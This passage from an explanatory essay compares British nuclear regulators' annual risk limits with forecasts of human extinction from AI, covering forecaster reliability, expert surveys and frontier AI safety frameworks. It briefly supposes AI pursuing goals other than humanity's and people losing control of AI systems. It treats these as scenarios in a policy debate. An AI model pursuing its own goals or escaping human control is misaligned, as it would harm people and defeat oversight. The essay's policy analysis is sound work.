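Economists usually don't start from a fixed limit. Growiec and Prettner ask how much existential risk a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who acts for all of humanity, would accept in exchange for faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. In their best outcome, AI does every economically valuable task better than people, shares humanity's goals and makes everyone vastly richer. In the worst, AI pursues other goals and humanity dies out, immediately or later. The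 planner compares the total welfare from each outcome, so a large enough gain could in principle justify a risk far above one in ten thousand per year.

A planner with what the economists consider a realistic aversion to risk pays a great deal to prevent extinction, and may prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk cannot be reduced to zero. The result reverses only if the benefit people get from extra wealth can grow without bound, because the gains in the best outcome can then outweigh the loss of everything through extinction. Even then, the planner pays a remarkable amount to lower the risk. The disagreement between HSE's rule and the economists' approach therefore matters most to someone who believes that more wealth would improve life without limit.

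## Whether expert forecasts are reliable enough for the comparison

HSE applied its limits to risks that engineers can largely calculate. In a *probabilistic safety analysis*, they list everything that could start an accident at a reactor, such as a broken pump or an operator's mistake. They draw event trees, which start from one of these events and branch wherever a safety system might work or fail, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. One reactor design involves many thousands of possible accident sequences.

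In a simplified example HSE gave in 1992, records from similar systems show that the main pumps supplying water to the boilers fail about once in 100 years of operation. The reactor should then shut down automatically, and experience and experiments suggest that the shutdown system fails about once in 100,000 attempts. The chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 million per year. The multiplication is valid only if no single event can cause both failures. Inspectors look for such events throughout the plant. For instance, if one electrical fault could disable both emergency pumps, they may demand that one pump run on steam.

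AI extinction forecasts have no comparable failure records to draw on. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources that estimate the chance of extinction or global catastrophe. Of these, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI.

### The argument that the forecasts are too unreliable

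In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these numbers. They accept that people can sensibly give probabilities for unique events, but they say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a number alone doesn't provide one. Forecasters could support an estimate with similar past events, a theory that produces the figure, or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI extinction forecasts have none of these.

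Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these helps much in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

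Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this is a matter of degree, because no event has one correct reference class. But the choice matters a lot for AI. Freitas Groff's results for extinction by 2070 vary by a factor of about 130 depending on how one combines the historical comparisons, and HSE's upper limit lies within that range.

Scientists can use theory to estimate the danger from asteroids. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and there is no accepted model of either.

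Carlsmith's six premises somewhat resemble one path through an event tree, but he had to estimate all the probabilities by judgement. Even people who share a model can disagree greatly about its inputs. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses causes a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment then fails, and the results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

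Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters to show why a good track record would not help much. One reports the true probability of every event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ only for very unlikely events, and even there their scores are almost the same. Under two standard measures of accuracy, the logarithmic scoring rule and the Brier score, it would take around a hundred million and a trillion forecasts respectively to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores better.

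HSE's upper limit corresponds to a 0.74% chance of extinction by the end of 2100, so a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% would put every conceivable cause of extinction above the limit. No realistic track record would reveal this habit. The logarithmic scoring rule encourages it, because a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

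Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high for other reasons. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out of the essay.

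### What the forecasters' record shows

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while domain experts had given 24.6%. Both groups expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

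Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all subjects, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so these results give no reason to prefer the experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI to the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse.

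Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters if they had to choose, because earlier research found that superforecasters outperform domain experts. The tournament gives little support for that finding, and on AI the superforecasters did worse than the experts. Underestimating the speed of AI progress does not necessarily mean underestimating the chance that AI kills everyone, but the superforecasters' extinction estimates were low partly because they thought AGI was unlikely to arrive by 2070. The objection that nobody has a relevant track record is therefore stronger than the suspicion that the estimates are too high.

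### Judgement in nuclear regulation

Nuclear engineers also use judgement to fill gaps in their reliability data. HSE acknowledged many such gaps and warned against taking a calculated chance of one in a million literally. The figure meant only that the chance was about a hundred times smaller than a risk people can judge from experience, such as dying in a road accident in a given year.

Human error was especially hard to quantify. HSE could estimate how often operators make simple slips, but it had too few past cases to predict how often they would misunderstand the state of a reactor, as they did at Three Mile Island. It judged that the human factors it could not otherwise quantify would raise the chance of a large release of radioactivity by less than a factor of ten in a well-designed system. In its original calculation, this kind of adjustment widened an estimate of about one in a million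 per year to a range of one in a million to one in 100,000.

Beard and colleagues point out that expert judgement is well established in many sciences. One method is to test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. In several studies, this predicted better than a simple average of their answers. But nobody can test experts this way on extinction, because there are no past cases to ask about.

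These precedents justify using judgement, but they don't make an AI forecast as reliable as a reactor calculation. HSE applied its factor of ten to a figure that engineers had calculated from thousands of sequences, many with measured failure rates. An AI forecast rests almost entirely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the estimate at the 75th percentile of experts in the tournament was at least a hundred times the estimate at the 25th percentile of superforecasters.

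Faced with missing evidence, HSE reached the opposite conclusion from Narayanan and Kapoor. In 1992 it would not credit computer software with a failure rate better than about one in 10,000 per demand, because engineers could not test a program on every possible input. If the shutdown system in the pump example relied on software alone, the calculated risk would rise from one in 10 million to one in a million per year, even if the program were flawless. HSE insisted on a simpler, hard-wired backup, and the operator had to demonstrate that the plant was safe.

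Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI, because restrictions limit people's freedom and cost them money. Much of the dispute over the forecasts is about who should bear this burden. If the forecasts are unreliable, the side with the burden can't meet it, whether that is developers who must show that the risk is low or governments that must show it is high before regulating.

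One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a prediction about an event with no precedent. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

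Gowers has acted on AI risk without settling on a probability. He wrote in October 2026 that he does not know how worried to be about extinction from AI, but he joined the scientific advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because the stakes are so high. His calculation of the lives saved by cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points does not require an estimate of the total risk, but it does assume that the total is at least 0.1%. Spread over a century, a 0.1% risk is ten times HSE's lower limit.

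### How much error the comparison can bear

The tolerable region is so wide that even a rough forecast can be informative. Over a 100-year horizon, it runs from a cumulative probability of 0.01% to about 1%. The table shows how wrong three extinction forecasts would have to be to cross each of these limits.

| Forecast for the next 100 years | Region | Error needed to cross the upper limit | Error needed to cross the lower limit |
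|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Intolerable | 10 times too high | 1,000 times too high |
| 1% | On the upper limit | Almost any error | 100 times too high |
| 0.1% | Tolerable | 10 times too low | 10 times too high |

If forecasters are accurate to within a factor of ten, a forecast of 10% means the risk is at or above the upper limit, and a forecast of 0.1% means it is in the tolerable region. If they can be wrong by a factor of 100, similar to the spread of forecasts in the tournament, neither forecast is enough to tell which region the risk is in. Only a forecast of 100% would then show that the risk is at or above the upper limit.

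Members of each group in the tournament also disagreed with one another. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the middle half of the AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability between 0.25% and 12%, which converts to between one in 31,000 and one in 610 per year. A quarter of the superforecasters gave it 1% or more, which converts to at least one in 7,800 per year. HSE's upper limit is therefore higher than the estimates of at least a quarter of the experts and lower than those of at least a quarter of the superforecasters.

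A government that doesn't know which forecasts to believe can weight them by how much it trusts each one. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that a forecast of 10% per century is right and an 80% chance that there is no risk. Its own estimate is then 0.2 × 10%, or 2% per century, about twice the upper limit. Moderate doubt about a high forecast is therefore not enough to make the risk tolerable. To get below the limit, the government would have to be at least 90% confident that the forecast is wrong, even if it assumed no risk in that case.

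The same arithmetic would make the alien landing an emergency if governments gave the 80% forecast much weight, but they would give it almost none because no argument supports it. AI forecasts have supporting arguments, but people disagree about whether those arguments justify 10% confidence or far less, and converting the forecasts into annual risk doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Doubt has the largest effect on very low estimates. Suppose a person puts the risk at 0.001% over a century, a tenth of the lower limit, but admits a 1% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the risk is really 10%. Their overall estimate should then be about 0.1%, ten times the lower limit. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's point that, for unlikely and severe risks, the chance of an error in the assessment often matters most. They add that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so a forecaster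 who takes that chance into account always has to guess it.

Converting a forecast to an annual risk removes none of this uncertainty. The formula uses only the cumulative probability and the horizon, so the result is no better supported than the forecast. It can look more like a measurement, however, because "10%" is recognizably a round number, while "one in 950 per year" resembles HSE's figure for road deaths, which came from counting deaths. If the forecaster's 10% really meant between 3% and 30%, the annual risk is between one in 3,300 and one in 280, so "about one in a thousand" is a fairer way to report the result.

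A fixed scale can still help people interpret the forecasts. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. If both figures cover a century, Khan's converts to an annual risk 16 times HSE's upper limit, and theirs to one 1.5 times the lower limit.

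### What AI developers and regulators use instead

HSE's limits are *risk thresholds*, which specify how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds*, which specify which model capabilities require the company to add safeguards, such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds and cite the same British nuclear limits. They prefer risk thresholds in principle, because a capability may be harmless if nobody is able or willing to misuse it. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions, because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between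 companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about possible attackers.

They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that threshold, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. A direct risk estimate above the threshold could still oblige the company to run more tests or notify a regulator. Risk thresholds could play a larger part in decisions as estimates improve.

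A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking outside assessors about only one step of an attack each, such as acquiring or releasing a biological agent. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would miss an attacker who spends several years developing a weapon with a model's help.

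Developers have adopted the capability thresholds but mostly not the risk limits that should support them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that company thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often omit how likely it is. Many developers also assess *marginal risk*, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's, so the total can grow unnoticed. If each new model added one in 100,000 to everyone's annual risk of death, each increase would look small, but ten would add up to one in 10,000, HSE's upper limit.

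Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Some researchers have nevertheless begun to develop something closer to a reactor analysis. They divided each of nine types of cyberattack into steps, estimated how much AI helps with each step, and combined the results. Loss of control over AI is harder to analyze this way because there are no relevant historical data.

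A review published in April 2026 contrasts the nuclear and aviation limits with practice in AI. It gives no example of a developer, law or code that sets a maximum annual risk of death from AI, though it could not cover limits introduced later that year. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Developers may express the risk in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers. The code's example of a numerical format pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, but leaves the values blank.

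Company documents are no more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does put numbers on expected deaths and economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), but it uses them to define which misuse counts as catastrophic, not to limit the chance of such an event in any year.

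*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers state their risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, they would describe a harmful scenario and set a maximum probability for it. HSE's figure of one in ten thousand per year would fit that format, with extinction as the scenario. The proposal does not specify who should choose the number. In American aviation, the regulator sets the limit, which is one per billion flight hours for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing.
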